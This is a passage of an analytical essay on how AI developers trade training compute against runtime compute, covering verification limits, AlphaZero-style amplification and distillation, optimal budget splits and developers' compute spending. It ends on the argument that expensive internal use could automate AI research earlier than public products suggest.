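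Two models can share a blind spot. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which used one AI system to attack another's proofs in economic theory, describes the risk that a flawed lemma both systems believe would pass undetected. Failing to find a mistake therefore doesn't show that a proof is correct. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives an example from the Langlands program, an abstract area of number theory, in which human readers and 12 rounds of AI review missed an error in a paper. A different AI checking method found the error without a proof checker, so a verifier made only of language models can work at the research frontier. But if each of the 12 earlier rounds had had an independent 30% chance of finding the error, the chance that all of them missed it would have been about 1%.

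### Tasks with no agreed answer

Writing a business plan or a novel has no correct answer, so researchers cannot measure p or f, but they can ask people which of two versions they prefer. Brown and colleagues cite work on chatbots in which using a model trained to score responses to pick the best of several gave better results than generating only one. They also list creative writing among the tasks that need better ways to compare samples.

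Gains of this kind are real but hard to turn into an exchange rate. The scoring model predicts what people like, and a large enough search will find text that the model rates highly for the wrong reasons, just as Cobbe and colleagues' system found wrong solutions that scored well. For decisions whose results take years to appear, even human ratings may be a poor guide. There is very little evidence that runtime compute can replace several OOMs of training compute on such tasks, mostly because nobody has a good way to collect it.

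### How many valuable tasks allow cheap checking

Villalobos and Atkinson were too pessimistic about mathematics in 2023, when they doubted that many economically important tasks would have answers that are easy to check. They counted formal proofs as checkable, but few people at the time could have turned a long research argument into one. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, in about 4,000 to 15,000 lines of Lean for each group of results.

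The same paper describes an earlier search by Google DeepMind in which experts had to grade 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems to find the 13 (6.5%) that were meaningfully correct. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told Anthropic that checking model-written mathematics is currently a very costly process led by people. When models can do the formalising, runtime compute replaces much of that labour as well.

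The doubt still looks right for most valuable work, though. Software is valuable and partly checkable, but ordinary tests pass some wrong programs, which is enough to stop a weak model from catching up by sampling. AI research is also only partly checkable, because an experiment produces a score but doesn't settle whether the idea was good. In law or management, a wrong answer may look fine for years. Developers can make more tasks checkable by writing better tests and more precise specifications, and AI now makes both easier to write. The wide exchange range is therefore likely to spread first to work whose requirements people can state exactly, and estimates of the exchange should include the compute and labour needed to state them.

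## Whether results found at runtime can be trained back into models

A developer who needs a thousand attempts to find one correct answer can keep that answer and train on it. If the model then solves similar problems at the first attempt, the developer needs to run the search only once and every later user benefits. The full loop is to run a model slowly to get better answers than usual, keep the good ones, train on them, and repeat with the improved model. Ord, following the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, calls the slow running "amplification" and the training "distillation".

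### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero, the method Jones used for his Hex agents, is the clearest example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The neural network starts with random parameters. Let p be its probability for each move and v its estimate of the game's result. Training repeats four steps:

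1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations through the search tree, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried.
2. The share of simulations that chose each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because the search has looked at what follows each move.
3. When the game ends, the rules give its result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
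4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z, and the updated network guides the next games.

The training step minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a penalty on large parameters. The squared term is the error in the predicted result, and the sum is smallest when p equals π. A better p then directs the next search towards stronger moves, and a better v judges the positions it reaches more accurately. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours.

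Nearly all the compute in this training run was runtime compute. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. At 40 milliseconds a move, 5,000 chips make about 4 billion moves in the nine-hour chess run, or about 90 for each of its 44 million games. At 800 simulations a move, that is about 3 × 10¹² passes through the network. Training used about 2.9 billion positions. If each takes as much compute as three passes, training took the equivalent of about 9 × 10⁹ passes. By this rough count, playing took several hundred times as much compute as training.

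### What the network keeps from the search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the same loop independently in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and tested its two halves separately on a 9×9 Hex board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on 400,000 example positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search without searching, so it played essentially as well as the search.

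They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided version beat the plain one in 97% of games. Each simulation took twice as long with the network, so a fair comparison is a plain search given twice as many simulations, which beat the original plain search in only 56% of games. If every further doubling gave the same advantage, plain search would need about 14 doublings, or more than 4 OOMs of runtime compute, to do as well as the guided version. That estimate is a long extrapolation, but training on the search's results clearly made further search far more valuable.

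*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why both search and a network are needed. Search finds strong moves in one position, but its results don't carry over to other positions, and a network can generalise across them.

### The same loop in language models

Reinforcement learning on checked answers works in much the same way, but it usually makes many separate attempts instead of searching a tree, and it uses a test or a known answer instead of the result of the game. Distillation can likewise train a model on the selected outputs of a slower system. Ord adds that developers can put the best outputs into the next model's pre-training data. They could generate proofs and programs and keep those that pass a check, or generate essays, edit them several times and keep the best.

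What the model learns depends on whether the training examples include the long reasoning. If they do, it learns to reason at length, and each long answer still uses runtime compute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model, s1-32B, that became a competitive reasoner after training on only 1,000 examples. Its scores rose when the software stopped it from ending its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". Because there were so few examples, they probably brought out an ability that pre-training had already produced. The training made runtime compute more useful without reducing the amount needed for each answer.

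A model trained only on examples of short reasoning answers quickly but may not benefit from more time. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a distilled chemistry model had inherited a habit of reasoning straight through to an answer. Prompting it to think more raised the average length of its reasoning from 488 tokens to 651, and prompting it to consider alternatives made it backtrack 2.4 times as often, but no prompt improved its accuracy.

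The results of much runtime search are never used for training. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) points out that existing methods often discard their attempts, and proposes using lessons from earlier attempts to guide later ones. This makes the search more efficient but doesn't improve the model itself, because it involves no training.

### What this does to the exchange

Suppose a slow system uses M times the compute of an ordinary answer, and a developer collects n of its answers for training. Generating them takes as much compute as nM ordinary answers, and training on them takes about 3n more if they are of ordinary length. If the trained model matches the slow system, each later answer saves M − 1. The developer breaks even after

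n × (M + 3) ÷ (M − 1) answers.

With M at 100 and n at 1 million, the developer breaks even after serving 1.04 million answers. When M is large, the break-even point is about the number of answers it trained on. If it can use only one in ten of the slow answers, it has to serve about ten times as many to break even, which is still few for a company that serves billions.

At 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per ordinary answer, the example takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP in total, or 0.02% of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. Users then need 2 OOMs less runtime compute per answer. Ordinary movement along an equal-performance curve would take far more training compute to achieve the same reduction, because it lacks the new data that shifts the whole curve. The developer can then run the improved model with extra runtime compute again and may get results that were out of reach before. Training and runtime compute are complements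 in such a loop, since more of one raises the value of the other.

Training runtime results back into a model weakens the objection that runtime compute is a recurring expense, but only to the extent that the trained model keeps the slower system's gain in capability. It also makes early, expensive demonstrations of a capability more important for forecasts, because they may supply the training data for a cheap version. The period in which only rich buyers can use the capability may therefore be short.

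Training on runtime results also makes it harder to separate training compute from runtime compute. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. If a developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute used for reinforcement learning. That share rises to 77% if the developer trains on one attempt in ten, and to 97% at one in a hundred. All of this counts as training compute, although generation is the same operation the model performs when serving a user.

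The boundary is even less clear when one model generates training data for another. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether a small model's total should include the training compute of a larger model that generated its data. Leaving it out makes distilled models seem to need very little training compute, while including it counts the same large training run in the total of every model trained on its data.

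### How much of the gain survives

Two 2026 papers report scores for the original model, the system that uses extra runtime compute, and the distilled model, so readers can calculate the share of the gain that distillation kept. *Neural Thickets* combines the answers of 50 variants of a small language model, then trains a single model on their responses to 500 problems. *Verify, Act, Distill* has a robot-control model propose several actions, uses a verifier to combine them, and trains the model to produce the improved action directly.

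| Task and model | Original model | Distilled model | Slow system | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 91% |
| Grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 79.8% | 84.3% | 87.1% | 62% |
| Robot control | 83.2% | 86.2% | 90.4% | 42% |

On the mathematics problems, a single model kept most of the gain at a fiftieth of the runtime compute. For the robot result, the share of the gain kept could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, because the 3-point improvement has a margin of 1.4 points either way. The share was lower where the original model was better, but three results are too few to establish a pattern.

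Repeated rounds of distillation keep improving results only if a slow system built on the distilled model beats the slow system built on the original. The robot policy did not meet this condition, since running the distilled policy slowly gave 89.8%, slightly below the earlier 90.4%. If about 90% is a fixed ceiling and each round closes 42% of the remaining gap, the fast policy would reach about 88% after a second round and then approach 90% without passing it. This would still save runtime compute, but it would not add abilities that the slow system lacked.

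One possible cause is that the verifier stayed the same while the policy improved. The verifier chose the better of two actions 82% of the time for an early version of the policy and 73% of the time for the later one, whose actions were probably harder to tell apart. The policy may also have proposed less varied actions.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, kept improving for a very long time by training on the results of its own search. Ord estimates that it went through about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each. Its progress levelled off after 40 days. Ord explains in his Forethought essay that the network could by then no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. With search, its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, it was 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. So even after all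 those rounds, most of the program's advantage over people still depended on runtime compute.

There is much less evidence of repeated rounds in language models. In October 2025 Ord wrote that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully on them, despite reports that OpenAI had trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1. He wrote that the method could fail because the gains might level off quickly, each round might need a larger model, or the rounds might take too long.

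### Serving users or training the next model

Ord separates runtime compute used at deployment from runtime compute used during training because they have nearly opposite consequences. When each task needs more compute at deployment, the same chips can run fewer copies, so the capability spreads slowly and its users pay for the extra compute. If the developer uses the extra compute during training and distillation works, the new model can run at full scale from the first day.

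Training runtime results back into a model also makes its parameters more valuable. Someone who steals a model that needs a huge amount of runtime compute still has to pay for that compute, which makes the theft less worthwhile. A model that has absorbed the results of long searches needs less of it, so the model is more worth stealing and, if freely downloadable, more useful to everyone.

Outsiders can see less of what happens during training. Ord notes that runtime compute used during training counts towards the 10²⁵-FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, but the threshold requires oversight only when a developer puts the model on the EU market. A company could go through many rounds of this training internally before anyone else knew how capable its models had become. Progress could then be faster than public models suggest, and the release of the internal models more abrupt.

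Ord expects compute at deployment to reduce the need for huge single data centres, because it is easy to spread over many sites. Some of the compute in the training loop is also easy to spread. In Anthony and colleagues' experiments, machines could search separate positions independently and return less than a kilobyte for each one. Training a large language model this way would need much more communication, at least to send each updated version to the machines that generate its training data.

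### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the reasoning methods of late 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

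Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train would perform equally well, at about one-ninth of the total cost. The estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. It also covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Reasoning models also write longer answers, so higher runtime compute offset some of the saving in training.

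OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long under competitive pressure, because larger models are slower to run in post-training and the methods needed many experiments and new data.

Developers could not keep scaling up post-training for long without also raising total training compute steeply. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further growth would add heavily to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

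The prediction was right. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that the company had never before used that many GPUs for pre-training, so the increase was not only in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The savings of 2025 therefore did not replace larger training runs for long. OpenAI combined the new methods with more pre-training, as one would expect if the two are complements.

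OpenAI also said that earlier models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training. This supervision used runtime compute during training, but it could have been anything from monitoring the run to grading answers. OpenAI's statement doesn't establish that repeated amplification and distillation works for language models.

### Where the loop breaks down

A wrong answer can do more harm in training data than at runtime, because it can affect every later user instead of one. If a weak model is rarely right, a verifier that accepts even 5% of its wrong answers can pass more wrong answers than right ones, and training on the accepted answers then mostly teaches mistakes. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that even in board games, search improves the policy only while the estimates of who is winning are accurate enough. The final result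 of each game keeps correcting those estimates, but a developer training a model to write business plans has no such correction.

Training on selected answers can also reduce the variety of a model's attempts. In an invented example, a model solves each problem in the easier half of a set on 10% of attempts and each problem in the harder half on 1%. Training raises the success rate on the easier half to 60% but eliminates the unusual approaches that solved the harder half, so the success rate there falls to zero. With one attempt per problem, the overall score rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model is therefore better for ordinary users but a worse starting point for the next search.

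*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) found a milder narrowing in models that search the web to predict events. When the teacher model searched without restrictions, students trained on its work tended to search only for material from shortly before the event. When the researchers constrained the teacher to search a wider range of dates, the students did the same. Developers can therefore design training to preserve some variety. Silver and colleagues did this in AlphaZero by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities, so that the search kept trying moves the network would otherwise ignore.

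The gains may also be limited to the tasks used for training. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network's 44 million training games would not have helped it play Go. Language models use one set of parameters for all tasks, so some transfer is likely, but Ord thinks training on runtime results may work only for mathematics and programming. If so, the remaining tasks would be the bottleneck to full automation, however little compute the trained tasks needed.

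## How to divide a compute budget between training and running models

A developer has to decide how to divide its compute between training a model and running it. If it spends too little on training, every answer takes more compute than necessary, and if it spends too much, the compute saved when running the model never makes up for the extra training. In a 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil showed that the best division depends only on the exchange rate r, and that plausible values of r lead to similar amounts of compute for training and running.

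### The split that uses the least compute

Let T be the compute for the training run and I the runtime compute for all the answers the model will ever give. If r is constant, the developer can replace T and I with

T × 10^(−t) and I × 10^(rt)

for any t without changing performance. Setting t to 1, for example, saves 1 OOM of training compute and adds r OOMs of runtime compute. The total is

T × 10^(−t) + I × 10^(rt).

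If T and I are already the best choice, this total must be at its lowest when t is 0, so its slope there must be zero. The slope is ln 10 × (rI − T), which is zero when

T = rI.

If using 1% less training compute (T) requires r% more runtime compute (I), the developer should keep shifting compute between the two until 1% of T equals r% of I. Training's share of the total, T ÷ (T + I), is then r ÷ (1 + r).

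Suppose r is 1 and a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) to train a model and 100 zettaFLOP to run it, 101 in total. If the developer trains with ten times as much compute, it can run the model with a tenth as much and get the same performance. The total falls to 20 zettaFLOP, 10 for training and 10 for running, which is about a fifth of the original.

If r is 1.5, 60% of the compute budget should go to training. If r is 2, two-thirds should, so a developer with 300 zettaFLOP should use 200 for training and 100 at runtime. If the developer used 150 for each, it could reach the same capability with a total of 283 by adding 0.1 OOMs of training compute and saving 0.2 OOMs of runtime compute. Starting from 200 and 100, the same change raises the total to 315, and the opposite change raises it to 317.

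The total changes little near its minimum, so a developer doesn't need to know r very precisely. The table compares the best split with two others at equal performance.

| r | Best training share | Extra compute if training gets 50% | Extra compute if training gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 6% | 22% |
| 1 | 50% | none | 67% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 2% | 112% |
| 2 | 67% | 6% | 154% |

Most central estimates of r for language models lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so an equal split would waste at most about 6%. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so saving 6% of them would be worth about 3% of revenue. But one budget should be more than ten times the other only if r is below 0.1 or above 10.

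### What the developer has to know in advance

The rule T = rI requires the tradeoff to hold only near the developer's current position, where r is measured. The fivefold saving in the first example also requires r to stay at 1 while the developer adds a full OOM of training compute.

The best split changes along real curves because r does. If a developer overtrains up to Epoch AI's 6-to-1 cut-off, r falls to 1/6 and the best training share falls to 14%. A company with very many users could therefore be right to spend most of its compute on running models, if it has already used up the efficient ways of reducing runtime compute. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way for its prediction of similar spending on training and running models to fail, though developers might also discover new ways to trade one kind of compute for the other.

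The developer also has to predict demand before it trains the model. Suppose r is 1 and it plans to use 10 zettaFLOP for training and 10 at runtime, but users ask for four times as many answers as expected. It then uses 10 for training and 40 at runtime. With an accurate forecast, it could have used 20 for each, so the error raises its total compute by 25%. It would also use 25% more compute than necessary if demand were a quarter of the forecast.

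If the demand forecast is correct, four times as many answers justify a training run twice as large, and each answer then takes half as much compute. In general, the best training run grows in proportion to demand raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 + r). This quantifies Ord's objection that runtime compute costs money on every task. Heavy use justifies a larger training run, but the training run doesn't have to grow as fast as use.

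A FLOP can also cost more at runtime than in training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data when they generate text. Sardana and colleagues cite chips running at 40% to 60% of their peak speed in training, but at as little as 1% when running a model. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that when chips run AI agents, a shortage of memory space can leave both their arithmetic units and their memory connections underused.

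If a runtime FLOP costs five times as much as a training FLOP, the developer should minimise T + 5I, which is lowest when T = 5rI. With r at 1, it should perform five times as many FLOP in training as at runtime, but spend the same amount of money on each. Training's share of spending should therefore still be r ÷ (1 + r), although its share of FLOP should be higher. This rule doesn't hold if the price ratio changes along the curve, for example because longer reasoning makes each token more expensive to generate.

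### Choosing model size and training data

Erdil's rule divides the budget but leaves open what kind of model to train. For overtraining, Sardana and colleagues had already turned that choice into a calculation. They choose the number of parameters N and of training tokens D to minimise

6ND + 2NU,

where U is the number of tokens that users will send and receive over the model's life. The prediction error, given by the Chinchilla formula, has to stay at a fixed target. A smaller N reduces the compute for each token in both terms but requires a larger D. The problem has no simple formula for an answer, so they solve it numerically.

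In their main example, a developer planning a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Running that model would take 5.2 × 10²² FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on enough extra data to match it, would take 2.8 × 10²² FLOP to run. Training the smaller model takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more, so the developer saves a net 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total for training and running.

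The more a model will be used, the more it makes sense to train a smaller model on more data. If a model must match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and process 10 trillion tokens in use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which uses 28% less total compute. If it must match a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and process only 100 billion tokens, the best size is still 6 billion parameters.

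This agrees with Erdil's rule. At the Chinchilla optimum, making the model slightly smaller takes almost no extra training compute, so r is extremely high and the best training share is close to 100%. The Chinchilla ratio of training data to model size is therefore ideal only for a model that will be run very little.

The savings can be much larger in money than in FLOP. For a developer who wants to match the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, a Chinchilla-style model takes only 1.3% more FLOP than the model that uses the least. But it costs 36% more than the cheapest model, because Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 50% of their peak speed in training and only 1% when generating text.

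Their own experiments give a reason not to shrink models as far as the formula recommends. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, though they trained only the smallest on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. Error kept falling as they added data, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predict. A developer who relied on such a formula would underestimate how much data a very small model needs, and might choose a model that is too small.

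### Choosing the number of samples as well

Sardana and colleagues assume that the model answers each request once. The Train-to-Test scaling laws of Roberts and colleagues, published in April 2026, add the number of samples, k. For a training budget C₁ and a runtime budget C₂ for each token served, they look for the N, D and k with the lowest error such that

6ND ≤ C₁ and 2Nk ≤ C₂.

They predict the result in two ways. One adds a term for repeated sampling to the Chinchilla formula:

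L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where L is now based on the probability that at least one sample is correct, and the constants come from fitting the formula to data. The other predicts how success rates vary across questions for a model of a given size and training, then averages coverage over them, because coverage calculated from the average success rate would be too high.

The data come from 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. The recommended models under both methods were far smaller, and trained on far more data, than those under the Chinchilla rule. The team fitted both methods to 85 ordinary models and used them to predict the results of 21 new, heavily overtrained ones. The first method had a relative error of 2.8% and the second 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

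In the word-prediction result described earlier, the winning model had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters and about 21 tokens per parameter. If all the passages had been equally hard, the larger model would have needed to be right about 14% of the time to get its score with two samples, while the smaller model would have needed to be right only 2.5% of the time to get its score with 27. On a set of synthetic reasoning questions, the best overtrained model scored 57.9% and the best Chinchilla-style model scored 18.4%. Some of the other gaps mean little, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions.

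Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on three sets of questions. Overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, and the best amount of overtraining fell slightly, but small models still scored higher than larger ones. On one set, the small model scored 56.1% and the larger one 29.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the models learned only from the answers, the scores were 66.8% and 57.6%.

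These results support overtraining for a developer who can recognise a correct sample. They don't show how to divide a total budget, because C₁ and C₂ are separate limits and compute can't be moved between them. The forecasts extend to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest run in the data. The runtime compute estimate, 2Nk, leaves out the KV cache, and counting it would favour larger models when answers are long.

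### Training once and running many copies

Someone who employs AI workers usually wants the most output from a given stock of chips, rather than the least compute for a given output, but the best split between training and running models is the same for both goals. Output grows with the stock of chips in an unusual way, though, because a company can train a model once and then run any number of copies, whereas every person has to learn a job separately.

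Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many" and derives its effect from two assumptions. Doubling runtime compute doubles output, since it pays for twice as many copies. And dividing training compute by x while multiplying runtime compute by xʳ leaves output unchanged. Together they imply that

output is proportional to I × Tʳ.

With r at 1, the argument compares four cases:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Runtime compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Output relative to A |
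|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

B runs twice as many copies of the same model as A. C has the same runtime compute as A, but its model is better trained and needs half as much compute per unit of work. D makes both changes, so doubling total compute quadruples output. For other values of r, doubling both budgets multiplies output by 2^(1 + r), which is 2.8 if r is 0.5 and 5.7 if r is 1.5. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

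The first assumption requires useful work for every additional copy, which could soon become a problem. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that two more years of chip production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers combined. If that many agents did the same kind of work, its price would fall, and four times the output would be worth less than four times as much. Epoch AI's calculation leaves out price effects.

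### Where the increasing returns end

The second assumption fails when more training no longer reduces the runtime compute a task needs. Epoch AI points out that it must fail eventually, since no model, however much it is trained, could produce an original token with less than about 1 FLOP. The argument therefore works only up to some level of training compute, which depends on the task.

How far that is matters a great deal. Start from model A and suppose that extra training is useful only up to a certain multiple of A's training compute. Beyond that, all additional compute goes to running more copies. With r at 1, output relative to A would be:

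| Total compute relative to A | No useful extra training | Useful up to 10 times | Useful up to 100 times | Useful without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 times | 199 | 1,900 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1,999 | 19,900 | 190,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the exchange range above A is one order of magnitude of training compute, increasing total compute a thousandfold increases output about 20,000-fold, instead of a million-fold. Once the range is used up, each further tenfold increase in compute increases output only about tenfold. A developer that has overtrained its model may already have used up much of the range.

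This limit applies to each task separately. Larger training runs can make new tasks possible, and most of the potential for trading training compute against runtime compute on those tasks may still be unused. Increasing returns could therefore continue across the economy after they had ended for each older task, but they would then depend on new abilities and no longer on the exchange rate.

Epoch AI also applies the argument to an imaginary economy in which AI workers make computer chips and all the output goes into making more. A fixed share of the chips does the training and the rest run the workers. More chips mean more training, which makes the workers more productive, so growth accelerates. In Epoch AI's example, r is 1, half of the chips do training, and the stock of chips and the training compute both start at 1. The equations give an infinite number of chips after about 3.1 units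 of time, so the assumptions must fail before then. If extra training stopped helping at some point, the stock of chips would grow at a fast but constant rate from then on.

### What developers spend

Developers' accounts usually separate research and development (R&D) costs from the cost of serving users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The figure was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their finances when they went public. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, models they never released and other research.

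The table combines these estimates with Epoch AI's figures for R&D and runtime spending, and with its finding that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. The last column leaves out all R&D except final training runs. It assumes that Denain and Wu's percentages also apply here, although they cover slightly different periods.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute to serve users | R&D share | Final runs' share of final runs plus serving |
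|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% | about 9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | – |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | about 46% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | about 71% |

If all R&D counts as training, Erdil's rule recommends OpenAI's budget for an r of 1 and Anthropic's for an r of 1.5. If only final runs count, it recommends OpenAI's budget for an r of about 0.1. The agreement in the first case is encouraging but weak evidence, because the result depends heavily on what counts as training.

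Newer figures for Anthropic show an even larger share of compute going to R&D. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, including infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year, and the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

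Final training runs are probably a small part of Anthropic's total compute spending. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That much compute would cost roughly $250 million, about 3% of the compute bill for half a year, if chip prices and utilisation are in the middle of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. Anthropic's actual costs per FLOP may be quite different.

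### Why real shares differ from the formula

Erdil's calculation doesn't easily account for experiments. A successful experiment leads to a better algorithm, which can reduce both the training compute and the runtime compute needed for a given performance. This shifts the whole equal-performance curve, so the experiment's value doesn't depend on r alone. A developer can reasonably use far more compute on experiments than on final runs if the improvements carry over to many later models. Competitors also gain when they learn what worked. Denain and Wu suggest this may be one reason MiniMax used a higher share of its compute for final runs, though three companies are too few to tell.

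When a company is growing rapidly, R&D takes a larger share of its spending in any one year than it does over a model's life. Suppose a company trains a model in one half-year and serves it in the next, and its spending grows fourfold a year, or doubles every half-year. If r is 1, its training spending now should match its runtime spending six months later, which is twice its runtime spending today. Training would then get two-thirds of the current budget, even though spending over the model's life is split equally. That is close to Anthropic's division in early 2026. Z.ai, which had revenue of only $27 million in the half-year in the table, may likewise have been training for customers it didn't yet have.

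The two budgets also overlap, since R&D includes a lot of runtime compute that developers use to produce training data and do research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute. OpenAI's own figures understate how much compute goes into serving its models, because they leave out what Microsoft uses to run those models for Microsoft's customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

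A company can also run out of chips to serve users after it has trained its model. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected a shortage of compute for agents that work with very long texts, higher prices for the best models, and a shift by everyday users to smaller ones. In such a year, the share of compute used to run models reflects how many chips the company could get, and it might have chosen a larger share if more had been available.

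Chips are improving faster at running models than their arithmetic speed suggests. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity, a standard measure of raw speed, grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI built a new index because FLOP/s can miss much of the improvement in running models.

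If the price of runtime compute relative to training compute fell in line with these figures, by a factor of about 1.8, a developer with an r of 1 should use about a quarter less training compute to provide the same service. Growing use has the opposite effect. With ten times as many answers, roughly the yearly growth in tokens that Epoch AI cites, the optimal training run would be about 2.4 times larger, even with cheaper runtime compute. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the growth in tokens comes from longer answers. Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier has grown faster than this, about fivefold a year, so saving runtime compute explains at most part of the growth. Developers probably train larger models mainly to get abilities that more runtime compute couldn't give the old ones.

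## Whether expensive internal use automates AI research earlier

A developer that sells billions of answers has to keep each one cheap, but it can spend far more on each answer it uses in its own research, because it needs fewer of them and can reuse a good one. If a company spends $12 billion a year on compute, a better training method that saves 1% of it is worth up to $120 million a year, so it hardly matters whether finding the method took $1,000 or $1 million of runtime compute. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that look for better training data. An expensive search may be worthwhile if its result improves many later training runs, while a cheaper one may be better for a single model.

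This suggests that AI companies could automate AI research earlier than their public products indicate. The argument has four steps:

1. With enough runtime compute, today's model can do research that would otherwise need a later, better-trained model.
2. A developer has few researchers and a lot of compute, so it can afford to run the model this way.
3. It does so internally before it sells the same ability at an ordinary price.
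4. The extra research is worth more than anything else the same chips could have done.

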